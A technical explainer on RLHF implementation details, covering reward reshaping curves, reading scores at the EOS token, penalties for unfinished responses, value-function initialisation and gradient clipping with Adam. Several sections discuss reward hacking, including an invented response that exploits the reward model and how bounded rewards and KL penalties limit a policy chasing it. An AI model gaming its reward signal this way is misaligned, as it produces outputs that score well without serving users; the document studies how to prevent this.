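They tested the transformation by training a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's dialogues, using reward models of 220 million parameters. They judged the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and with a bigger PaLM 2 model. The models trained on transformed scores did better under both judges at every level of KL divergence. Comparing models at equal divergence matters because a flatter reward also keeps the policy closer to the reference, which a larger β could have done without the transformation.

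At similar divergence, training on the transformed scores also produced fewer responses with very low or very high raw scores. The policy less often formatted answers as lists or told people to consult a professional, both of which the reward models overrated.

The same derivation gives a way to combine several rewards. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum of the two log-sigmoids is the log-probability that the response is good in both respects. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good in each respect, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, but the transformed sum makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely as the other at β = 1. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the transformed sum helped even when the policy had moved too little from its starting point for much reward hacking,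 so limiting reward hacking is not the log-sigmoid's only benefit.

### The centred sigmoid

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages over $M$ responses from the reference policy:

$$\tilde r = \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r - r^{(m)}_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The result, which lies between 0 and 1, is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the response to one from the reference policy. The curve is steepest where the two scores are equal, which is roughly where training starts, and flattens in both directions. So slightly improving a very poor response barely raises the sigmoid, but it raises the log-sigmoid by almost as much as it raises the reward model's score.

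The next table shows the standardised results of applying each transformation to the invented batch. Assuming A to F are typical of the reference policy, the reference score is 2.2 for the log-sigmoid (the 85th percentile) and 1.2 for the sigmoid (the mean).

| Response | Raw score | Untransformed | Clipped at 5 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | +0.02 | +0.40 | +0.71 | +0.74 |
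| B | 1.9 | −0.16 | +0.08 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| C | 1.6 | −0.26 | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| D | 1.2 | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| E | 0.8 | −0.54 | −0.62 | −0.56 | −0.73 |
| F | −0.5 | −1.00 | −1.45 | −1.97 | −1.72 |
| G | 9.0 | +2.34 | +2.05 | +1.45 | +1.66 |

Both curves give A a clearly positive weight and push hardest against F, the worst ordinary response.

Fu and colleagues first tested whether limiting the reward helps. They trained Gemma2-2B on about 33,000 prompts. With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the policy's win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model fell. Replacing the score $r$ with $\min(r, 5)$ reduced this over-optimisation, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1.

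They then compared several treatments at β = 0.005. The length-corrected win rates below are against the supervised fine-tuned model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. MT-Bench rates answers to two-turn questions out of 10, and the supervised fine-tuned model scored 4.56.

| Treatment of the score | Win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.93 |
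| Standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.0 | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0 | 1.26 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 4.82 |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8 | 5.06 |

The clipped run failed although its reward was bounded. A likely reason is that the running mean rose with the policy's scores and raised the ceiling. A fixed ceiling, such as 5, avoids this problem.

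### Saturation or a larger β

It's surprising that min-max rescaling did almost as well as the sigmoid. Once a run's most extreme scores have appeared, the rescaling only shifts and divides the scores, so it doesn't flatten at the top. But dividing by the full range raises the effective β. If the raw scores span 20 points, a β of 0.005 has the same effect as a β of 0.1 on raw scores, and Fu and colleagues had already found that 0.1 helped. The sigmoid also raises the effective β, at least fourfold, because its slope never exceeds ¼. A good part of the improvement in the table may therefore come from a stronger KL penalty.

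This also makes the comparison unfair to the log-sigmoid. Its slope can reach 1, so the same β restrains the policy less. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, tried many values of β. The table doesn't show which curve would perform best if β were tuned separately for each.

A longer run gives better evidence for saturation. When Fu and colleagues trained for two passes over the data instead of one, the win rate fell with min-max rescaling but held up with the sigmoid. This would be expected if the effective β keeps rising with the score under the sigmoid but stays nearly constant under min-max rescaling.

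Fu and colleagues also argue that a bounded reward makes the value function easier to train, and the value loss was steadier in their runs. Their theorem adds little to this, because its bound on the variance of the return is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is a million at their setting of γ = 0.999. A final score between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above ¼, which is a simpler and more useful bound.

They repeated the comparison between raw scores and the sigmoid on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues with four base models. With PPO on raw scores, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama 3.1 8B's also collapsed. Both runs remained stable with the sigmoid. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward.

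The benefit was smaller under GRPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores and ended near 62% with the sigmoid. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 84% compared with 81% with the sigmoid. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to GRPO having no value function to destabilise. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies small differences and undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening at the top of the curve. Running GRPO without the division would help to distinguish between these explanations.

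Even with PPO, the sigmoid did little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Fu and colleagues say its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so a developer who stops training at a slightly wrong time loses less. Two of them also judged 200 answers from the sigmoid run by hand and preferred the policy's answer to the reference about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. This supports the judge's reliability, but they did not compare the sigmoid with raw scores by hand.

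### Llama 2 removed the sigmoid

Meta transformed its scores in the opposite direction. *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its open chat models, describes reward scores that had passed through a sigmoid and so lay between 0 and 1. Before adding the KL penalty, Meta computed

$$\tilde r = \mathrm{whiten}\big(\mathrm{logit}(R_c)\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The logit undoes the sigmoid. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009 before the logit and by 2.3 after it, so improving an already excellent response again raises the reward noticeably. Meta applied the logit and whitening to increase stability and to balance the reward properly with the KL penalty. Because the whitening came before the penalty, it changed the effective β. Meta set β to 0.01 for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and to 0.005 for the larger ones.

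Meta did reshape the reward in another way. The combined score $R_c$ was the safety model's score if annotators had tagged the prompt as risky or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. For a prompt not tagged as risky and a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9, raising the safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises the combined score from 0.14 to 0.9, or by about 4 points after the logit. A weighted sum would have let high helpfulness make up for poor safety, which this rule mostly prevents.

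*Llama 2* reports that Meta found no sign of over-optimisation when it checked its scores against a more general reward model, and suggests that regular updates to the reward models may have helped. Meta also trained for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop early. So a developer who regularly updates the reward model and stops training early enough may not need a reward curve that saturates.

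### The reference point becomes a setting

A constant added to every raw score cancels out of the RLHF optimum, but it matters once the score passes through a curve. With a fixed reference of 0, the log-sigmoid has a slope of only 0.008 at 4.78, the average score of Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward models, so applying it to them would lose most of the signal before training begins. For a 2.8B model whose scores average −1.5, the slope would be 0.82. Scale also matters, because doubling the raw scores makes the curve twice as steep.

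Wang and colleagues' ablations fit this. Subtracting a reference score without the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory of baselines predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 did worse than using raw scores. Fu and colleagues likewise found that an uncentred sigmoid performed much worse than a centred one. When they moved a steep sigmoid three points to the right, the policy learned slowly at first and over-optimised later.

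Using a reference need not take much compute. In Fu and colleagues' tests, one reference response per prompt worked about as well as ten, and it can be scored before training starts because the reference policy is frozen. *Generator-Aligned Reward Modeling with Target-Aware Bounded Optimization for Visual Generation* (2026) proposes a similar curve for image models, with a slope near 1 below a target and near 0 above it. It sets the width of the bend to half the interquartile range of real samples' scores, so the curve adapts to each reward model's scale.

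How fast the curve should flatten is unsettled and depends on the goal. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved in *InfAlign* that to beat the reference policy as often as possible for a given KL penalty, the ideal reward is the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower, with ties counting half. This share depends only on the ranking of responses, so it removes both the arbitrary zero and the scale. The ideal reward changes if users will see the best of several samples, or if an attacker will pick the worst. Curves designed for these cases improved win rates by up to 3 to 8%.

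### Good, excellent and exploitative responses

When the reshaped reward flattens at the top, the policy stops learning to turn good responses into excellent ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that over-optimisation comes mainly from the reward model's failure to tell excellent responses from merely great ones. It improves the reward in that range with written rubrics, developed by comparing strong and varied responses. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch worked on both this paper and the log-sigmoid. The two approaches are compatible, because a developer who trusts the reward model further up the scale can raise the reference score.

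Fu and colleagues measured how far the reward model could be trusted in their case. Its estimated chance of beating the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, the estimate became unreliable. The sigmoid's slope at this point is still 64% of its maximum, so higher scores continue to earn more reward even though the responses may not be better. However, the total reward left to gain is only 0.2.

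Some tasks call for the opposite curve. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight to rare responses with very high rewards, and tests this on problems such as navigating mazes and optimising code. An exceptional score is usually a real achievement when the reward is the measured speed of a correct program, but in RLHF it is more often a reason to doubt the score.

No increasing curve can correct the reward model's ranking, so G still scores higher than A whatever the bound, but the bound does affect how common G becomes. At the optimum for β = 0.05, training on raw scores multiplies G's odds relative to A by about 10⁵⁷. The log-sigmoid multiplies them by about 150,000, and the sigmoid by about 100. If the reference policy writes A a million times as often as G, G completely replaces A with raw scores but remains 10,000 times rarer than A with the sigmoid.

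That protection disappears if β is too small. At β = 0.005, the sigmoid multiplies G's odds by about 10²⁰, and only stopping training early would keep the policy from finding it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes, more generally, that a reshaped reward cannot withstand very aggressive optimisation, so developers should combine it with limits on how far the policy drifts.

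### Clipping from below

A ceiling removes differences between high scores, and a floor does the same to low ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, use a floor when training a model to write reasoning that helps it predict a known answer. The raw reward $R$ measures how probable the answer's tokens become after the reasoning, and $R_{\text{base}}$ is the same quantity with no reasoning at all. The transformed reward is

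$$R' = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{base}}),$$

and the code then standardises $R'$ within each group. Suppose four attempts differ from the baseline by +0.30, +0.10, −0.05 and −0.60:

| Difference from baseline | Advantage without the floor | Advantage with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | +1.08 | +1.63 |
| +0.10 | +0.49 | 0.00 |
| −0.05 | +0.04 | −0.82 |
| −0.60 | −1.61 | −0.82 |

The floor concentrates the positive weight on the best attempt, but the policy can no longer learn that the last attempt was far worse than the third. If all four attempts fall below the baseline, every transformed reward is zero and the policy can't learn which reasoning was least harmful. In ordinary RLHF, a floor at the reference score would discard about half of the differences between responses at the start of training, when the policy and the reference policy are still the same. The log-sigmoid instead preserves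 differences among responses below the reference score, where it is steepest.

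## Where the score is read: final tokens and unfinished responses

The arguments about shifting, whitening and reshaping scores hold only if the raw score measures people's preferences. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the one at the EOS token, so the others have no defined relation to those preferences. If the code reads the wrong position, or the response has no EOS token, PPO optimises one of these other numbers.

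### One position too early

Huang and colleagues print the outputs of a 1B reward model along a summary that ends "leave me alone?":

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The true score is 0.65. Reading one position too early gives 0.24, and reading two positions too early gives −1.83, which is 1.5 standard deviations below the true score for a reward model of that size.

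The gap between the last two outputs depends on how the text ends, so the value function can't absorb the mistake as it would if every score fell by the same amount. The question mark probably gets a high output because the summary looks complete at that point, and a summary that stops without punctuation might lose several points. The policy would then learn to finish with whatever the reward model rates highly just before the end. Training doesn't crash, and the reward curve still rises because PPO is optimising the misread score.

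The score can be read at the EOS token or at the position before it, as long as reward model training and PPO use the same position. Huang and colleagues read it at the EOS token in their 2024 paper, but their 2023 reconstruction of OpenAI's code describes a later OpenAI codebase as reading the position before it. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when someone combines one project's reward model with another project's PPO code.

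Running PPO's scoring function on the reward model's validation pairs is a simple way to check that it reads the score at the right token. The scores should match those from the reward model's training code almost exactly. In Huang and colleagues' test, moving the padding from one side of the prompt to the other changed a 6.9B model's average score by only about 0.0005, so a gap of several tenths suggests a wrong index.

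### Finding the end of a response

To find the EOS token, Huang and colleagues' code looks for the first padding token and takes the token before it. If there is no padding, it takes the last token.

This search can fail when the prompt is padded. PPO code pads short prompts on the left because generation has to continue from the prompt's last token. A search that starts at the beginning of the row finds padding at position 0 and steps back to −1, which in Python means the last position in the row. That position is correct only for responses that fill the whole row. Prompts that need no padding don't trigger the bug, so only some of the scores in a batch would be wrong.

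Using the EOS token as the padding token causes a different error. Many tokenisers have no padding token, so people commonly reuse EOS. The first padding token found is then the EOS token, and stepping back one position gives the question mark's output of 0.24.

Huang and colleagues advise against using EOS as the padding token for another reason. Supervised fine-tuning leaves padding out of the loss, so if EOS is also the padding token, it is left out too and the model never learns to stop. During PPO, such a model would often run to the length limit, so the code's rule for unfinished responses would determine a large share of the rewards.

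The same confusion can affect the policy update. verl's advantage code takes a mask that should be zero only after the EOS token, so that the EOS token is included. If the padding and EOS tokens are the same, a mask that drops every padding token also drops the EOS token, and the policy gets no gradient for producing it.

OpenAI's 2019 code always read the score at the last position of a fixed-length response, so it did not need to search for where the response ended. It sometimes cut a response short and padded the rest, which left padding at the last position. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the network's outputs at padding positions repeat those at the last real token. If the reward output does the same, the last position still gave the last real token's score.

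### What an unfinished response earns

A response that reaches the length limit without an EOS token has no valid score. Developers have handled this in several ways, which can have opposite effects.

In OpenAI's 2019 work, the code replaced a response's score with −1 if the response had no full stop between tokens 16 and 24. OpenAI had already normalised the scores, so −1 was one standard deviation below the pre-trained model's average. If the scores were roughly normal, about a sixth of that model's responses scored lower.

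Huang and colleagues kept the reward of −1 for summaries with no EOS token and called this the "EOS trick". They suspect, but could not confirm, that OpenAI's later summarisation work did the same. The trick gives every response a defined reward and is meant to discourage overlong responses. But Huang and colleagues did not scale their scores, so −1 no longer has a fixed position in the score distribution.

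In their published examples, one 6.9B reward model scored summaries of four posts, written by policies of several sizes. The scores appear to be centred, since the four human-written reference summaries average 0.56, much closer to the target of zero than to the uncentred validation mean of 4.78 for a reward model of that size. Eleven summaries by supervised fine-tuned models average −1.1, and five of them score below −1. A fixed score of −1 would therefore be about average at the start of training.

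For some prompts, a score of −1 would reward an unfinished summary. One of the posts asks how to stop thinking about someone, and the supervised models' summaries of it score −3.4, −3.6 and −3.2. If the value function predicted about −3.4 for this post, the last token of an unfinished summary would get an advantage of +2.4. PPO's summaries of the same posts average 3.6, so by the end of training a score of −1 is a penalty of more than four points relative to that average.

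Huang and colleagues report that their trained models always learned to end with an EOS token, so the early incentive seems to have done no lasting harm. Their supervised models had already learned to end their summaries, so PPO probably sampled few unfinished ones while the −1 score still favoured not finishing.

Hugging Face's *PPOv2 Trainer* documents an earlier version of TRL, which replaced the score of an unfinished response with a fixed value. The current version instead subtracts a positive penalty from the score, and only if the user sets one. Subtraction keeps the undefined score in the reward. This score is often very low, as in Huang and colleagues' examples, where ten unfinished texts from pre-trained models score between −5 and −9. But the score can also be high if the length limit falls just after a question mark.

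*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets the reward for a truncated response to a large negative number such as −10, and *Tulu 3* (2024) also uses a penalty of −10. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* multiplies the reward for such a response by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which is set to 0 in its example configuration.

The table shows these repairs applied to two unfinished responses, with reward model outputs of 0.24 and −6.72 at their last tokens. Both values appear in Huang and colleagues' examples, but they come from different reward models.

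| Repair | Last output 0.24 | Last output −6.72 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | −6.72 |
| Replace with −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Subtract 1 | −0.76 | −7.72 |
| Replace with −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Multiply by 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing −6.72 with −1 raises the reward by almost six points. Multiplying by 0 raises it to 0, which is the score of an average reference summary if the scores are centred. Multiplication makes sense when rewards are 0 and 1, because it treats an unfinished answer as wrong. With rewards of −1 and 1, an unfinished answer would get 0 and score higher than a wrong one.

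A score of −10 is low enough to rank unfinished responses last with most reward models, but if the code standardises scores, it also shrinks the differences between finished responses. Suppose finished responses have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.9, and one response in twenty is unfinished. The −10s raise the batch's standard deviation to about 2.9, which shrinks those differences by a third. A value slightly below the lowest scores in the reward model's validation data would still rank unfinished responses last, and would shrink the differences less.

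Penalising unfinished responses is less clearly justified for reasoning models, because the policy may have been on its way to a correct answer. The DAPO settings in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* limit responses to 20,480 tokens, leave truncated responses out of the loss, and add a separate, softer penalty for excessive length.

### How the final score reaches earlier tokens

Even a valid score arrives only at the last token, and GAE has to carry it back. Leaving out the KL penalty and discounting, and writing $n$ for the number of tokens after position $t$, the advantage is

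$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l}) \;+\; \lambda^{n}\,\tilde r \;-\; V(s_t).$$

With λ = 0.95, the transformed score $\tilde r$ has a direct weight of only 0.077 in the return estimate for a token 50 positions before the end, and just over half of the total weight falls on the value function's next 14 predictions. If those predictions don't yet reflect the score, the update for that token contains almost no information about how the response scored.

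The value function has the same problem, because its training target is this advantage plus its own old prediction. If it learned each position separately, information about the score would travel back roughly $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ tokens with each round of training. A 53-token summary would need a few rounds, and an 8,000-token chain of reasoning would need about 400. A neural network generalises between positions, so it should learn faster, but long responses remain much harder.

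The penalty for unfinished responses fades in the same way. The −1 is applied at the last sampled token, although the policy may have passed a good place to stop 40 tokens earlier.

### Starting the value function

OpenAI's 2019 code set the value function's output layer to zero, so its first predictions were all 0. Huang and colleagues initialize their value function from the reward model, citing earlier work in which this improved the first policy gradients and reduced drift. The reward model has learned a lot about good and bad summaries, but its outputs before the EOS token are low, and the value function starts by predicting these low values.

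A single choice illustrates the problem. Suppose the policy is halfway through a summary. If it continues, it will write 50 more tokens before the EOS token and score 0.65. If it ends the summary now, it will score −1. A value function copied from the reward model predicts about −5 at every remaining position, and one that starts at zero predicts 0. The advantages of the next token are:

| Value function | λ | Continue | End now |
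|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the reward model | 0.95 | +0.43 | +4.00 |
| Copied from the reward model | 1 | +5.65 | +4.00 |
| Starts at zero | 0.95 | +0.05 | −1.00 |
| Starts at zero | 1 | +0.65 | −1.00 |

In the first row, ending now gets a far larger advantage than continuing, even though it leads to a worse summary. Ending gives the real score immediately, which is well above the predicted −5, while the advantage of continuing depends mostly on later predictions that are also −5. At λ = 1 those later predictions drop out of the formula, so the two advantages differ by 1.65 points, the true difference in score.

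Starting the predictions at zero works here because the scores are centred on zero. If typical scores were around 5, predictions of 0 would be too low and favour ending early. OpenAI's 2019 responses had a fixed length, so they could not end early.

Huang and colleagues used the combination in the first row, but their PPO models wrote longer summaries than the supervised models. The incentive to stop early must therefore have been weak or short-lived in their runs, probably because the value function had at most 53 tokens to correct. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that the starting point made little difference in the end.

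### Collapse in long chains of thought

The value function's starting point seems to matter a great deal when responses are much longer. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a short round of supervised training on examples of long reasoning, then trained it on competition mathematics using PPO with λ = 0.95 and a value function initialised from a reward model. Soon after PPO training began, responses became much shorter and accuracy fell.

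A rule-based checker gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning, and the KL coefficient was zero. The collapse therefore couldn't have been caused by a reward that favoured short text or a KL penalty that grows with length, which leaves the advantages as the likely source. Yuan and colleagues plotted the advantages by position and found that early tokens received the largest ones, while the value function's predictions started low and rose along the response.

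They conclude that the policy came to favour early tokens and therefore wrote less. That explanation is incomplete, because a bias that depends only on a token's position is just a baseline. To shorten responses, the bias has to differ between ending and continuing at the same position. The first row of the table above has such a difference, provided the value function starts well below the actual rewards. This difference would also explain why the problem is worse in long responses, where the final reward has almost no direct weight on early tokens. At 1,000 tokens from the end, that weight is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5\times10^{-23}$.

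Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, changes two things. Before PPO starts, they freeze the policy and train the value function on its responses, with λ = 1. During PPO, they keep λ = 1 for the value function's targets and use a lower λ for the policy's advantages. With pretraining, the responses no longer collapsed. The table gives accuracy on the AIME competition with a context of 8,000 tokens:

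| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.9 for the policy | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.95 for the policy | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO, λ = 0.99 for the policy | 41.9 |

The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the 49.0 seems to come from a run with a 16,000-token context, so the fair comparison is between 5.6 and 41.9.

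It is less clear which change raised the scores. Yuan and colleagues also list a run with λ = 1 for both the policy and the value function, and its scores match the third row on three of four measures, including both for AIME. The third row is therefore probably the same run, in which case they didn't test a pretrained value function with λ = 0.95 throughout. They also don't report a run with separate λ values but no pretraining. The jump from 5.6 to 29.4 may come from both pretraining and raising λ.

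The amount of value pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect the longest run overfitted. In the first phase of pretraining, the value loss drops quickly as the predictions reach the right range. It then falls more slowly, which they interpret as the value function learning which tokens help. Centring scores or copying a reward model's bias can at best help with the first phase.

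*VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes for long reasoning and describes response lengths collapsing under plain PPO. It takes its explanation of the collapse from Yuan and colleagues, so it adds little independent evidence about the cause.

Later research suggests that a good starting point is not enough. With λ = 1 and only a final reward, the advantages of two successive tokens differ by the change in the value function's prediction between them. *TPPO* (2026) reports that standard PPO value functions fail to track these changes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that people have turned to methods without value functions because accurate ones are difficult and expensive to train. Those methods give every token of a failed response the same negative advantage, including tokens in correct early steps. The paper proposes a value function that generates text before estimating how well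 a response is going.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) addresses the mismatch directly by training a reward model that can also serve as PPO's value function. It puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the value function has to predict only the score. If the reward model's outputs before the EOS token were reliable predictions of the final score, initialising the value function as a copy of the reward model would no longer start PPO with the large bias shown in the table.

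### Separating the causes of length changes

Other parts of PPO can also change response length. Reward whitening adds a penalty or bonus to each token, and reward models may score longer text higher. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) points out that the expected KL penalty adds up over tokens and so lowers the reward of longer responses. In its experiments, an extra reward for length consistently produced longer reasoning, while training without it worked only in some settings.

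A run in which every finished response scores 0, with no KL penalty or reward whitening, could separate these causes, because the rewards would not favour any response length. One could compare value functions that start from the reward model, from zero and from pretraining, each at λ = 0.95 and λ = 1. If the explanation above is right, responses should shorten quickly only when the value function starts from the reward model and λ = 0.95.

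This first comparison should use prompts on which the policy nearly always finishes, so that unfinished responses don't affect the results. To test the repairs, one could keep the pretrained value function, lower the length limit until perhaps a tenth of responses are unfinished, and compare giving those responses a reward of −10, −1 or 0 with leaving them out of the loss. Rewards of −10 and −1 should make responses shorter, and −10 should have the larger effect unless advantage whitening removes most of the difference. With a reward of 0, length should stay about the same.

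If few responses in an existing run are unfinished, repairing their scores can account for only a small part of any change in the results. When the supervised model finishes 999 responses in 1,000, for example, the repair sets only one score in 1,000 and is unlikely to account for a large change in average length.

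## Whether gradient clipping only limits the step size

Once the code has turned scores into token weights, many PPO implementations apply one more limit, this time to the gradient. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss on one minibatch, with one entry for every weight in the model. Its global norm is its length:

$$\lVert G\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i G_i^2}.$$

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than the threshold $c$ to length $c$. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares this to a fuse, because it limits the gradient's size without changing its direction. That is true for a single batch, but a training run adds up many batches, and clipping can change the direction of their sum.

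### What clipping does to a series of batches

Suppose three successive batches have gradient norms of 0.5, 0.8 and 20. Without clipping, the third gradient accounts for 94% of the sum of the norms. Clipping at a threshold of 1 reduces its norm to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, so its share drops to 43%.

Clipping can change where training goes. If the long gradient points directly against the other two, plain gradient descent on the three batches moves 18.7 units in its direction without clipping. With clipping, it moves 0.3 units the other way, even though clipping does not change the direction of any of the three gradients.

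Global-norm clipping shrinks all the token weights in a batch by the same factor. In the invented batch of eight responses, G, which exploits the reward model, has a standardised score of +2.34, and F, the worst ordinary response, has −1.00. If clipping halves the gradient, these effectively become +1.17 and −0.50. Clipping can therefore only reduce the influence of the whole batch, not G's influence relative to the other responses in it.

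The threshold also interacts with a constant reward scale. If the code does not whiten the advantages, multiplying every reward by 100, including the KL penalty, turns the three norms into 50, 80 and 2,000. Clipping then cuts all three to 1, and each batch supplies a third of the total length. Dividing the rewards by 100 instead leaves every gradient below the threshold, and the long one keeps its 94%. In general,

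$$\mathrm{clip}_c(kG) = k\,\mathrm{clip}_{c/k}(G),$$

so multiplying the gradient by $k$ has the same effect as dividing the threshold by $k$ and multiplying the learning rate by $k$. The argument that other settings can absorb a reward scale still works, but the clipping threshold is now one of the settings that someone has to retune. Advantage whitening removes this problem for the policy's part of the loss.

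If nearly every batch's gradient exceeds the threshold, clipping is effectively normalised gradient descent, which scales every gradient to the same length. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019) showed in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training* that, with matching settings, the two methods' step sizes never differ by more than a factor of two.

### How much of this Adam cancels

These examples assume plain gradient descent, whereas RLHF code usually uses Adam or AdamW. Adam's step for each weight is

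$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are the running averages of the weight's gradient and of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero (unrelated to the $\epsilon$ in ratio clipping). Multiplying every gradient in the run by $k$ multiplies both $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by $k$, so the constant cancels apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$.

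If every batch's gradient norm exceeds 1.0, lowering the clipping threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 barely changes the updates, because it halves every gradient and Adam cancels the halving. If some batches have norms below 1.0, the lower threshold shrinks their gradients by less than half or not at all, which gives those batches more weight relative to the others.

Adam does not remove differences in gradient norm between batches. Its running average of squared gradients commonly has a decay rate of 0.999, so it reflects roughly the last 1,000 steps, which can be a large part of an RLHF run. Adam therefore divides gradients with norms of 0.5, 0.8 and 20 by similar numbers, and the gradient with norm 20 still counts for much more than the others.

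A very long gradient also has a lasting effect. Suppose one batch's gradient is 100 times the usual size in every weight. With Adam's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, it raises $\sqrt{\hat v}$ by a factor of about 3.3. The weights move by about three times the learning rate on that step, and by about 30 times the learning rate in total before the batch's contribution to the average $\hat m$ fades. Ordinary gradients then produce steps only 30% of their usual size, and still only about 41% 700 steps later. Clipping the long gradient before it reaches Adam prevents both the large move and the smaller steps that follow.

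*Training nGPT* (2026) describes an optional clipping method designed for this problem. It limits each entry of the gradient based on that entry's past squared values, before Adam adds the entry to its averages. Unlike global-norm clipping, this can change the direction of a single batch's gradient.

### The ε discrepancy between PyTorch and TensorFlow

In their 2023 reconstruction of OpenAI's RLHF code, Huang and colleagues found that even the small constant $\varepsilon$ can matter. Both averages start at zero, so Adam corrects them for being too small early in training. PyTorch corrects $v$ before adding $\varepsilon$, while TensorFlow adds $\varepsilon$ to the uncorrected value. With a decay rate of 0.999, TensorFlow's $\varepsilon$ is effectively about 32 times larger than PyTorch's at the first step and about 1.3 times larger after 1,000 steps.

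PyTorch therefore takes larger steps at the start of a run with the same settings. Huang and colleagues took the prompts, responses and rewards recorded from OpenAI's original code and compared the policies after two epochs of training:

| Measure | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
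| Tokens affected by ratio clipping | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The placement of $\varepsilon$ explains nearly all of the difference, because the last column almost matches the first. GPT-2 reached about the same final performance with either version. With the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused spikes in the scores and in the KL divergence, which reached 17.5 in one seed of the sentiment task.

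A possible reason is that the same gradient norm, spread over more weights, leaves a smaller gradient for each one. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights and GPT-2 XL about 1.5 billion. With a gradient norm of 1, the typical gradient per weight is $9\times10^{-5}$ in the small model and $2.6\times10^{-5}$ in the large one. If $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, the first step in such a weight, as a fraction of the learning rate, is:

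| Model | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.08 | 0.72 |

So the gap between the libraries would grow from about fourfold to more than ninefold, provided both models have similar gradient norms.

Whether Adam is insensitive to gradient scale therefore depends on $\varepsilon$. In the TensorFlow case for GPT-2 XL, doubling the gradient would nearly double the first step. With PyTorch's default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, the first step would barely change.

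### The value loss in the same norm

Whitening the advantages removes the effect of the reward scale on the policy gradient but not on the value gradient. If the rewards are ten times larger, the value function's errors grow about tenfold, and so does the gradient of its squared error. In layers below the value function's output, the gradient can grow even faster, because it passes through output weights that must also grow to predict larger returns.

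Suppose the policy and value parts of the gradient each have length 0.5 and are perpendicular. Their combined norm is 0.71, below a threshold of 1. After a tenfold increase in reward scale, the policy part is still 0.5, but the value part is 5 and the combined norm is 5.02. Clipping divides everything by about five, which cuts the policy part to 0.10. What happens next depends on how the code arranges the two models:

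| Arrangement | Policy gradient after clipping | Effect on the policy's steps with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks, separate norms | 0.50 | None |
| Separate networks, one norm | 0.10 | Smaller at first, then restored if the clipping factor stays constant |
| Shared weights, one norm | 0.10 | About a seventh of their former size |

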